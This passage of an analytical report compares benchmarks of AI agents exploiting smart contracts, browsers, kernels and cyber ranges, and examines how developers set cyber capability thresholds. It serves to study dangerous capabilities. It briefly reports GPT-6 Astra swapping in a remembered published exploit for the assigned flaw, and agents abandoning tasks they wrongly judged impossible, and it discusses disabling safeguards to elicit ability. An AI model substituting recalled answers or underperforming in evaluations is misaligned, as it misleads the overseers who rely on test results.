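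Leaked answers can greatly inflate a score. Park and Gleason's success rate fell from 50% to 10% when they blocked records of the theft. SCONE-bench's cutoff dates prevent a model from remembering a theft but wouldn't stop an agent from looking one up during the test. Xiao and colleagues don't describe blocking such records. CyberChainBench withholds its transaction-tracing tool during exploitation and lets agents reach only approved services. Those services include block explorers, which are searchable public records of a blockchain, and Park and Gleason's agent found its answers through a block explorer. How well CyberChainBench's protection works depends on how narrowly Huang and colleagues limited access to the explorers.

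Memory seems to matter less for exploitation than for detection. Huang and colleagues compared thefts from before 2025 with those from 2025 onwards. Detection scores were 12 to 16 points lower on the later thefts, but exploitation scores were only about 2 to 6 points lower. They say all the later thefts came after every model's training cutoff, but OpenZeppelin reports that Opus 4.6's training data runs to May 2025. If that is correct, their claim is wrong and the true effect of memory could be somewhat larger. It still makes sense that memory would help less with exploitation, because recalling that a contract had a reentrancy bug answers most of a detection question but doesn't produce a working exploit.

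The studies also tested different thefts. Park and Gleason tested only price manipulation, which is harder than a missing permission check. Peng and colleagues used archives other than DeFiHackLabs and included only recent incidents.

### Test conditions or real progress

The oldest models in the table have the highest rate, although newer models ought to score higher. Improvement in the models therefore can't explain why SCONE-bench's result is so far above those of the two studies that followed within about five months. The models of late 2025 would hardly have scored above zero if Peng and colleagues had tested them.

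Some models appear in more than one study, so their results can be compared more directly. Opus 4.6 exploited none of Peng and colleagues' 22 incidents but scored 37.4% in CyberChainBench. An agent with a 37.4% chance of exploiting each incident would fail 22 in a row only about once in 30,000 tries, though this comparison is rough because CyberChainBench gives partial credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro also exploited none of the 22 incidents but scored 20.2% in CyberChainBench. GPT-5.4, which ran in Codex both times, succeeded on 10% of Park and Gleason's cases and scored 43.3% in CyberChainBench.

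The hint about which function to attack, the partial credit and the tool that reports the profit after each try are more likely causes of GPT-5.4's higher score than an easier mix of cases, because the model did even better on CyberChainBench's medium tier, where flash-loan attacks are common. Peng and colleagues may also have got zeros because their intermediary supplied different models from the ones it advertised.

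Most of the disagreement between the four studies thus comes from how they tested and which thefts they chose. Nobody can yet tell how much each condition contributes, because the studies differ in nearly all of them at once. Testing one agent on the same incidents, adding the contract details, the capital and the extra attempts one at a time, would answer much of that question.

Comparing models under the same conditions shows real progress. In CyberChainBench, the exploitation score rose from 17.5% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 43.3% for GPT-5.4. This increase took only a few months and equals almost half the spread between the four studies. A published exploit rate can therefore be out of date and still be too high for an agent that works without help.

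Test conditions also affect how well simple cases predict hard ones. Money, contract lists and hints should help an agent only a little with a missing check but a lot with a flaw spread over several contracts, so a test that provides them will tend to narrow the gap in success rates between the two. A very strict test can hide the gap altogether, as when Peng and colleagues' agents failed to exploit even the flaws that nearly all of them could detect.

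### Scores for the newest models

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) appears to report the most recent exploitation scores on a smart contract benchmark. It tested Anthropic's models from the previous year on an updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts from 2026, all later than the models' training cutoffs. Each model again had eight attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release largely because of its skill at building exploits, succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million. The next model took about $20 million.

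Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% for thefts like these, given eight attempts. Even 78% is well above Opus 4.5's 65% on its 20 cases, but the two sets of thefts differ. Cheng and colleagues report the other models' results mainly as revenue and don't give their success rates on the same 12 thefts, which would be the best measure of progress.

The updated benchmark has no difficulty tiers, but two of its cases separated the strongest models from the rest. Only Mythos Preview exploited Makina, a DeFi platform that lost about $5 million to a flash-loan attack, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited Truebit. Makina fits the idea that weaker models fail on attacks with several steps, but Truebit's flaw was a mostly shallow integer overflow. Truebit was probably hard because models had to read a contract without published source code.

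Cheng and colleagues attribute the revenue gap largely to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit every case. Unless its simulated attack on Makina took far more than the real thief did, that case explains only about a third of the $15 million, so Mythos Preview must also have taken more money from flaws that both it and the runner-up exploited, or exploited other flaws that the runner-up missed. The team also reports that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, but with only 12 cases, a single case as large as Truebit can change that figure a great deal.

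A model more capable than Mythos Preview also couldn't score higher than 12 out of 12, though it might need fewer attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem in other security tests, where GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum although Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits.

Developers have since moved to tests on ordinary software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers four tests of cyber capability, none involving smart contracts. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists several security results that OpenAI reported for that model, also none on smart contracts. As of early December 2026, no smart contract exploitation score appears to be public for any GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 model, or for any Claude Mythos model after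 the Preview.

*AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) describes a newer test of detection, in which the audit firm Dedaub ran AI agents on code from eight of its own audits and hid the reports from them. Dedaub sells audits, so it has an interest in showing what agents miss. But comparing agents' findings with hidden reports on working projects is a harder and more realistic test than many benchmarks, provided the reports were not already public when the models were trained.

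GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are the newest models with published scores for both simple and multi-step exploits, and those scores come from CyberChainBench. Cost is unlikely to be preventing an update, since GPT-5.5's run through all 200 exploitation cases cost less than $500.

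## Evidence from ordinary software

No GPT-6 model has a public score on smart contracts, so evidence about the newest models has to come from ordinary software such as browsers, web applications and company networks. Tests on such software can also show whether the gap between simple and complex attacks is specific to DeFi.

### Difficulty measured in human time

Security researchers often measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Cybench* (2024), an early benchmark, took 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, where teams break into deliberately flawed programs to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. It rated each task by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the agents tested in 2024 solved only tasks that the fastest team had finished in 11 minutes or less.

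The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines four levels: technical non-expert (a technical background but little security experience), apprentice (one to three years in security), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (over ten years).

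AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, a model also succeeded on expert tasks for the first time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later pass rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. As in CyberChainBench, models could complete some harder tasks while still failing many easier ones.

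A time horizon condenses such results into one number, the length of task (in human time) that a model completes with a given probability. The usual calculation is the one-ability formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If a is 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 11% of eight-hour ones. If the formula holds, results on short tasks are enough to calculate results on long ones.

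Published estimates of models' time horizons at a given date differ widely. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, put the 50% horizon of the best models at six minutes in June 2025, while AISI put it at over an hour by the middle of that year. The two estimates used different tasks, and Peters gave the models only one attempt at each task.

The estimates agree much better about the speed of progress. Peters found that horizons doubled about every five months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for its 80% horizon, down from its estimate of eight months in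 November 2025 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded what AISI's tasks could measure. The suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with a low token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how steeply these models' success would fall on longer ones. It also notes that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard, so a long task is not necessarily a deep one.

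### Isolated tasks and long attacks

Each task in that suite tests a skill in isolation, but an attack on a company takes dozens of steps in the right order. To test agents on such sequences, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI counts the steps an agent completes, so it can measure progress even when the attack fails.

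AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview reached the end in 6 of 10 attempts.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If an agent completes each step with probability q, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing all 32 steps is q³². That chance is 3% if the agent is 90% reliable at each step, 27% at 96% and 52% at 98%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step could explain Mythos Preview's rise from three finishes to six, but with only ten attempts each time, the rise could also be luck. Real steps also vary in difficulty, and agents tend to get stuck at particular ones.

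Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worse on this range than their scores on isolated tasks suggested. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks at all four levels. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the isolated tasks because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether the models lacked a particular security skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

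In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular, a firm that evaluates models' security skills, also finds that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. It argues that tests of single tasks therefore underestimate the risk. That seems backwards, since a test that misses these failures should make a model look more dangerous than it is.

The best models have since overcome much harder ranges. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for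 GPT-6 Astra. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test, and nobody defended the network. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-defended company's network, but they can't explain why two models always succeeded and a third never did. AISI's longest isolated tasks would barely have shown this difference, because the earlier GPT-5.5 was already close to perfect on them.

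### From a known bug to a working attack

The dispute about finding flaws and building attacks also arises in ordinary software. In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent receives a description of a known bug and the project's code, and must produce an input that triggers the bug. The benchmark covers 1,507 bugs in 188 projects. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time when it came out in June 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

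Triggering a bug may only crash the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent an input that triggers a bug and tests whether the agent can turn it into an attack that runs code without permission. The 898 cases come from ordinary applications, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. Most involve memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The agent proves its success by retrieving a flag, and another AI agent checks that it used the intended bug.

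The agents had two hours per case, with standard protections switched off.

| Model | Applications (520 cases) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (21%) | 38 (21%) | 12 (6%) | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (14%) | 27 (15%) | 22 (11%) | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7%) | 15 (8%) | 1 (1%) | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 15 |
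| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (1%) | 3 (2%) | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (1%) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Opus 4.6 reproduced bugs well enough that the researchers used it to write some of the benchmark's triggering inputs. Yet it exploited fewer than 2% of the cases, about a tenth as many as Mythos Preview. It showed a similar gap in Peng and colleagues' test of real thefts. Some of the 898 bugs may be impossible to exploit, so the percentages probably understate every model's skill, but that doesn't affect the comparison between models.

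When Wang, Schiller and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, the extra time helped only the stronger of two models. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Peng and colleagues also allowed six hours, so their zeros may partly reflect models that couldn't use the time. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a bug impossible to exploit. Park and Gleason's agent similarly abandoned attacks that it wrongly thought were unprofitable.

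The three best models succeeded about equally often on the browser engine and on ordinary applications, although the researchers describe the engine as substantially harder. The success counts are lower for the engine mainly because it has fewer cases. The kernel was harder for all three models, but not to the same degree. Under the one-ability formula, the odds of success on applications divided by the odds on the kernel should be the same for every model. The ratio is about 1.2 for GPT-5.5, 3.9 for Mythos Preview and 15 for GPT-5.4, though the last figure depends on a single kernel success. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel bugs and Mythos Preview 12, even though GPT-5.5 did much worse on applications. That difference could be luck, and Mythos Preview worked from slightly different instructions, but a buyer who ranked the two by their results on applications might have chosen the wrong one for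 kernels.

Shallow bugs weren't always easier to exploit. In the browser engine, agents succeeded more often on bugs reported by people than on bugs found by fuzzing, which is automated testing with huge numbers of unusual inputs. Wang, Schiller and colleagues suggest that many fuzzing bugs are shallow or hard to turn into an attack, while people tend to report bugs with a clear impact.

Standard defences widened the gap between strong and weak models. When the researchers repeated every successful case with these defences switched on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 of its 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120, and GPT-5.4 in 3 of 54. The other four models failed in all of their combined 38 cases. Their success on unprotected programs did not predict whether they could attack protected ones.

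A newer benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), may help show where agents fail. It tests them on finding, triggering and patching 920 bugs, but does not require a working attack.

### Missing checks in web applications

Business-logic flaws are more like insecure direct object references (IDORs) than memory errors, with which they have little in common. In an IDOR, a web application shows a record to anyone who requests it by its identifier, without checking that they are allowed to see it. To spot this, a reviewer has to know who should have access, as with missing checks in smart contracts.

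Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested two agents with 2025 models on 11 large open-source web applications. DZone reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 4 found 46 real flaws and Codex with o4-mini found 21, but over 80% of each agent's reports were false alarms.

Claude Code's reports were more reliable for IDOR, a logic flaw, than for cross-site scripting, a very familiar pattern in which an attacker gets a website to run code in another user's browser. In Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, about 22% of the IDOR reports were real, compared with 16% (12 of 74) of the cross-site scripting reports. If bugs lay on a single scale from shallow to deep, the cross-site scripting reports should have been more reliable.

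Codex did show the expected order. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* reports that none of its five IDOR findings was real, compared with 8 of its 17 findings of path traversal, a familiar flaw that exposes files outside the intended folder. But familiarity did not guarantee success, since none of its 28 findings of cross-site scripting was real either. These figures cover only the flaws the agents reported, so they don't measure how many the agents missed. Results also varied a lot between runs, with three identical runs on one application producing 3, 6 and 11 findings.

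How widely the relevant code is spread may explain the odd result better than the bug's depth. Cross-site scripting has a well-known form, but confirming it may require following a piece of data through many files, while a missing permission check can sometimes be obvious from one function. According to Plushcap's summary of *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, the agents did best when the authorisation code was absent or sat in a single function or file, and struggled when it was spread over several. The agents found 15 real IDORs and raised 93 false alarms. Peng and colleagues' agents were similarly uneven on missing checks in smart contracts.

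Newer models still seem to miss most of these flaws. In a 2026 test with 275 hand-checked examples, Semgrep found that Anthropic's Claude Security, running on a Mythos model, identified 13.9% of the real IDORs, compared with 11.3% for OpenAI's Codex Security and 59.9% for Semgrep's own product. Semgrep was advertising that product and had an incentive to choose a test that suited it, so its lead may be overstated. But even if Claude Security's true rate were twice as high, it would still miss most authorisation flaws, although it runs on a family of models that is very good at building attacks from memory errors.

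It is unclear from Anthropic's figures how well its models find logic flaws. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic listed 37,966 candidate bugs its models had found over the previous year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%, a far lower rate of false alarms than in Semgrep's first study. But those totals combine all kinds of bugs, and a high share of valid reports doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. When it introduced Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it could discuss fewer than 1% of that model's discoveries because the rest were still unpatched, so its published examples may not be typical.

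### Where the comparison with DeFi breaks down

Skill on ordinary software doesn't reliably predict skill on smart contracts. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 did about equally well at exploiting CyberChainBench's easy and medium cases, but in ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 exploited almost eight times as many bugs as Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, yet it matched Opus 4.7 on CyberChainBench's hard exploits. That match could be a coincidence because there were so few hard cases. Opus 4.7 also did poorly in ExploitGym partly because it tended to give up early. Even so, anyone who estimated these models' ability to exploit a lending contract from their results on ordinary software would have been badly wrong.

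One reason is that the two kinds of attack draw on different knowledge. Exploiting a memory error requires understanding in detail how a program behaves as it runs, but not knowing what a token is worth or why someone would give money away. None of the ordinary software tests described here measures economic reasoning, so a model could improve on all of them without getting better at recognising a flaw like Euler's.

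Long attacks also fail for different reasons. An agent can replay a DeFi attack exactly on a fork, but Linux kernel attacks are much less predictable. Wang, Schiller and colleagues explain that other processes disturb the kernel's memory, some bugs depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash gives the attacker very little information about what went wrong. Part of the drop in scores on the kernel therefore comes from obstacles that a DeFi attacker doesn't face. A run on Zero Energy tests whether an agent can keep a plan going for 15 hours, whereas most DeFi thefts fit in one transaction, even if preparing it takes a lot of thought.

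With smart contracts, an agent can also see from its account balance how much an attempt gained or lost, whereas a flag only shows whether the attempt succeeded. The agent can then adjust the amounts and try again on the same fork, which makes it easier to improve an attack that already partly works. The balance is less helpful when an attack needs several contracts at once, because each part may lose money until the agent combines them all.

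## What the evidence means for capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer commits to stronger safeguards. It lets a company plan its response before it has built the dangerous model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy of this kind paired levels of capability with required protections, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy.)

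The developer then needs a way to tell when a model has reached the threshold. Tests built from simple bugs cost little to run and are quick to grade, so they would be convenient for this purpose if a high enough score meant that a model could also exploit deep flaws.

### The thresholds of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it judges that its safeguards make severe harm unlikely enough. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

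OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The model must be able to either develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, and a hardened target is one with extra defences. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The definitions may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

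Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, defines its one cyber threshold by harm. A model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so a theft that a human would have committed anyway does not count.

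The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic deals with cyber attacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a legal requirement. That framework sorts models' capabilities into tiers.

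The companies also differ in the evidence they accept. OpenAI classified Astra using public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, and none of the tests it listed involved smart contracts. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. These can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. Anthropic does not specify tests in advance for the thresholds in its scaling policy, because it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will be decisive. Instead, it argues each case in a published risk report.

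OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to separating familiar bugs from novel, multi-step attacks, but a model can reach it by meeting either of two conditions, and only the second requires a novel strategy. The first concerns zero-days, which can be shallow. The two that models found in Xiao and colleagues' scan of live contracts were both simple mistakes in one place. Neither condition mentions economic reasoning, and it is unclear whether a DeFi lender would count as a hardened critical system. Google's definition doesn't distinguish attacks by depth.

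### The argument for a simple proxy

A developer who wanted to use simple bugs as a stand-in for deep ones could argue as follows:

1. Scores on shallow bugs measure a general ability to attack software.
2. The same ability determines how well a model handles deep flaws.
3. A cut-off on shallow-bug scores therefore marks the point at which a model can exploit deep flaws.

There is decent evidence that shallow-bug scores measure something general. One factor explains much of the variation in scores across ordinary benchmarks, and in CyberChainBench the agents that did better on easy exploits tended to do better on hard ones. But the scores also measure memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was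 given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI accepts that such recall may have inflated the result.

The claim that the same ability determines performance on deep flaws is weaker. Astra's results were uneven on Sandbox Bench, a new internal test made almost entirely of zero-days. It beat four of five programs that run code, but only five of fourteen that read files and one of three that filter network traffic. A single ability would produce the same pattern if some of the targets were harder, so these results don't refute the claim. Park and Gleason's experiment is better evidence against it. Written guidance raised their agent's success rate on price manipulation from 10% to 70%, although the model, and so its general ability, stayed the same. General ability evidently matters for deep flaws, but so does knowledge of how similar attacks work.

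Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the developer also knew how much harder the deep flaws are. Under the one-ability formula with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% on easy cases will score 73% on hard cases if they are one unit harder on the formula's scale, but 27% if they are three units harder. The developer can find out which gap applies only by testing the model on hard cases.

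A developer could run the hard cases once, work out how scores on them relate to scores on the easy test, and then rely on the easy test for a while. This would save effort because companies test many intermediate versions of each model. But the relationship may not last. The two Claude models in CyberChainBench differed much more on hard exploits than on easy ones. Training a model specifically on long attacks could change the relationship even more, and the developer would have to run the hard cases again to find out.

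### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A company can use a test to rule a danger out, by treating a low score as a sign that the model is safe, or to rule it in, by treating a high score as a sign that the model is dangerous. Ruling a danger out requires a test on which dangerous models almost never score low, while ruling it in requires one on which safe models almost never score high. A test can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. For example, passing a very difficult exam is strong evidence of ability, but failing it is only weak evidence of a lack of ability.

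Both uses follow from the same rule of probability:

odds after the test = odds before × P(score | dangerous) / P(score | safe)

A low score is reassuring only if safe models get low scores much more often than dangerous ones do.

OpenAI's handling of Astra involved both. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It had not shown that the model was that capable, but it tightened its security controls and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet them. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to rule the capability in.

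The most persuasive evidence came from letting Astra attack real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, although the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. A working attack like these is close to proof that a model has the ability, so no further statistics are needed.

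Failures are much harder to interpret than successes. OpenAI also reports tests by Irregular in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven labelled "Elite". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone who saw only the seven Elite results might have concluded that Astra was below the Critical level. The two sets of tests may have defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI also gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access.

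The same caution applies to the 110 failed attempts on real thefts that Peng and colleagues recorded. Those failures would have been a poor basis for ruling out deep exploits, because the same agents also failed on the shallow flaws.

### An alarm on easy exploits

The scores that Huang and colleagues published for each difficulty tier of CyberChainBench can show how a capability threshold would have worked, although they did not propose one. Suppose a developer had decided to strengthen its safeguards once a model scored 45% on easy exploits. No model would have reached that threshold, since the highest easy score was 41.8%, even though the hard score rose from zero for GPT-5.2 to 33.2% for GPT-5.5.

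Five of the ten configurations would have triggered an alarm set at 39%, including GPT-5.5, which scored 33.2% on hard cases, and Opus 4.6, which scored 13.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 would not have triggered it, although both did better than Opus 4.6 on hard cases.

If we count a hard score above 15% as dangerous, six of the ten configurations are dangerous and four are safe.

| Alarm on easy exploits | Alarms raised | Dangerous configurations caught | False alarms |
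|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| 39% | 5 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| 25% | 7 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| 20% | 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

The alarm at 39% is of little use whether or not it goes off. If a model had a 50% chance of being dangerous before the test, that chance would fall only to about 31% without an alarm and rise to about 73% with one.

The alarm at 25% looks far better, because it catches all six dangerous configurations and raises one false alarm. This is the strongest argument for a simple proxy, since a low enough cut-off on easy bugs can work as a screen even if easy scores are a poor guide to a model's exact ability on hard ones. But a good cut-off is easy to choose after seeing the results. Catching six out of six is also compatible with missing up to 39% of dangerous models in the long run, by the same calculation that gave an upper bound for Peng and colleagues'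 agents. The 25% cut-off also leaves very little room for error, since GPT-5.2 scored 24.7% on easy exploits and zero on hard ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.3% and 19.5%.

The right threshold also depends on how much risk the developer will accept. If a score of 10% on hard cases counted as dangerous, MiniMax-M2.7 would qualify, with 12.0% on hard cases and only 13.2% on easy ones. An easy-case threshold low enough to flag it would flag nine of the ten configurations. With only about 22 hard cases, the difference between a "safe" 13.0% and a "dangerous" 16.0% is less than one case.

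### Damage or difficulty

Simple bugs have caused some of the largest losses, which challenges the assumption made so far that a threshold should detect deep flaws. In Cao and colleagues' data, access-control incidents cost about six times as much as flash-loan attacks. SafeMoon's attacker took $8.6 million by exploiting a missing check. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between a contract's complexity and the money taken from it. A model could therefore cross a threshold defined by damage, such as Google's, before one defined by difficulty.

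The two kinds of threshold would also rank models differently. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.4 averaged 43.3% on exploitation and took $25.3 million in simulated profit, while GLM-5.1 averaged 24.9% but took $35.0 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly below Opus 4.6 but took almost twice as much, $44.7 million compared with $24.2 million. This is probably because a few cases are worth far more than the rest, so an agent's total depends mainly on which of those it happens to solve. GLM-5.1 would not have triggered an alarm set at 39% on easy exploits, but two models that took less money would have.

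Simple bugs don't necessarily add up to a catastrophe, though. In Xiao and colleagues' scan, the models' exploits yielded about $1.30 per contract searched. At that rate, stealing $1 billion would require searching about 770 million contracts, but BNB Chain gained only 9.4 million in the half-year the scan covered. Severe harm from simple bugs would have to come from the rare contracts that hold a great deal of money and still have an obvious flaw. Human thieves look for those too, so part of that harm would not count as additional under Google's definition. AI adds more harm where nobody was looking, such as in old or unpublished code.

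Deep contract flaws have not yet caused harm on the largest scale AI developers consider. One of OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios for cyber misuse is an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The 276 attacks that Wu and colleagues studied cost $524 million over more than five years. DeFi contracts hold about $88 billion, so a deep flaw in a large lender could cost billions, but the record so far gives little reason to treat deep flaws as the main route to severe harm.

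A practical drawback of a damage threshold is that damage depends on much besides the model. Deposits grow, token prices rise and developers repair their code, so a model could cross the threshold or fall back below it without changing. No benchmark can directly measure the effect of these changes. A difficulty threshold is easier to test, but it can miss a model that does great harm with ordinary attacks.

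A capability threshold can also miss a model that helps people without replacing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the definition of the High level for cyber "pretty vague" and notes that it requires the model to automate the work, although AI might make human attackers far more effective before it could automate the work. The commentary regards cyber misuse as fairly low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because people will probably notice small attacks before large ones and the company can withdraw the model.

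That reassurance is weaker for DeFi. A theft is usually irreversible, so withdrawing the model protects only later victims. No one can withdraw an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the third-highest simulated profit of the ten configurations. Google recommends only moderate security against the theft of its models at the cyber threshold, on the related argument that automated defence and social adaptation can limit the harm. Defenders of Ethereum contracts may adapt more slowly than those of ordinary software, because a contract's code cannot change after its creation.

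### What a prepared user could do

A capability threshold concerns what people could do with a model, while a test measures what the testers got it to do. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and if testers put less effort into it than an attacker would, the model will seem safer than it is.

Giving an agent guidance about DeFi can affect its success more than whether a bug is easy or hard. With guidance, Park and Gleason's agent went from 2 successes in 20 to 14 in 20, a 21-fold increase in its odds of success. For the five configurations that did best on CyberChainBench's easy exploits, the odds of success on easy cases were only 1.3 to 4.3 times the odds on hard ones. The comparison is rough, because CyberChainBench already gives agents hints, and Park and Gleason drew their guidance from the cases they tested. Even so, a developer with an excellent set of hard cases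 could still badly underestimate a model by testing it without giving it any knowledge of DeFi.

Google accepts that outsiders may put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own evaluators do, and concludes that evaluations need to be conservative. It tries to test models with suitable scaffolds and extra computing power. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, and in 2024 it adopted a general requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries.

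For smart contracts, matching that effort would mean giving the agent the resources of a competent thief, including accounts of past thefts, a tool that calculates profits, and many attempts. It would also mean switching off refusals, which can completely hide a model's ability. OpenAI's published results for Astra used the access it gives approved security professionals, so they reflect what a trusted user could do more closely than what the public could.

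OpenAI deliberately barred its staff from sharing their knowledge with the model in its expert tests. That suits the Critical definition, which is about working without human intervention, but it doesn't address the commentary's worry about assisted attackers. A model that fails to exploit a lending contract on its own might succeed if someone with a few years' experience suggested which two contracts to look at together.

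### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a separate test on hard cases, with its own score and alarm. It requires no assumption about how scores on easy cases relate to scores on hard ones, but it needs many cases to rule anything out. By the same calculation as for Peng and colleagues' agents, excluding a 5% success rate takes 59 failures in a row, and excluding 1% takes 299. CyberChainBench's exploitation task probably has only about 22 hard cases. At GPT-5.5's average of $2.39 per exploitation case, running 299 would cost about $715, though hard cases may cost more than the average. The main difficulty would be finding and reconstructing that many complex thefts, and there may not be enough of them.

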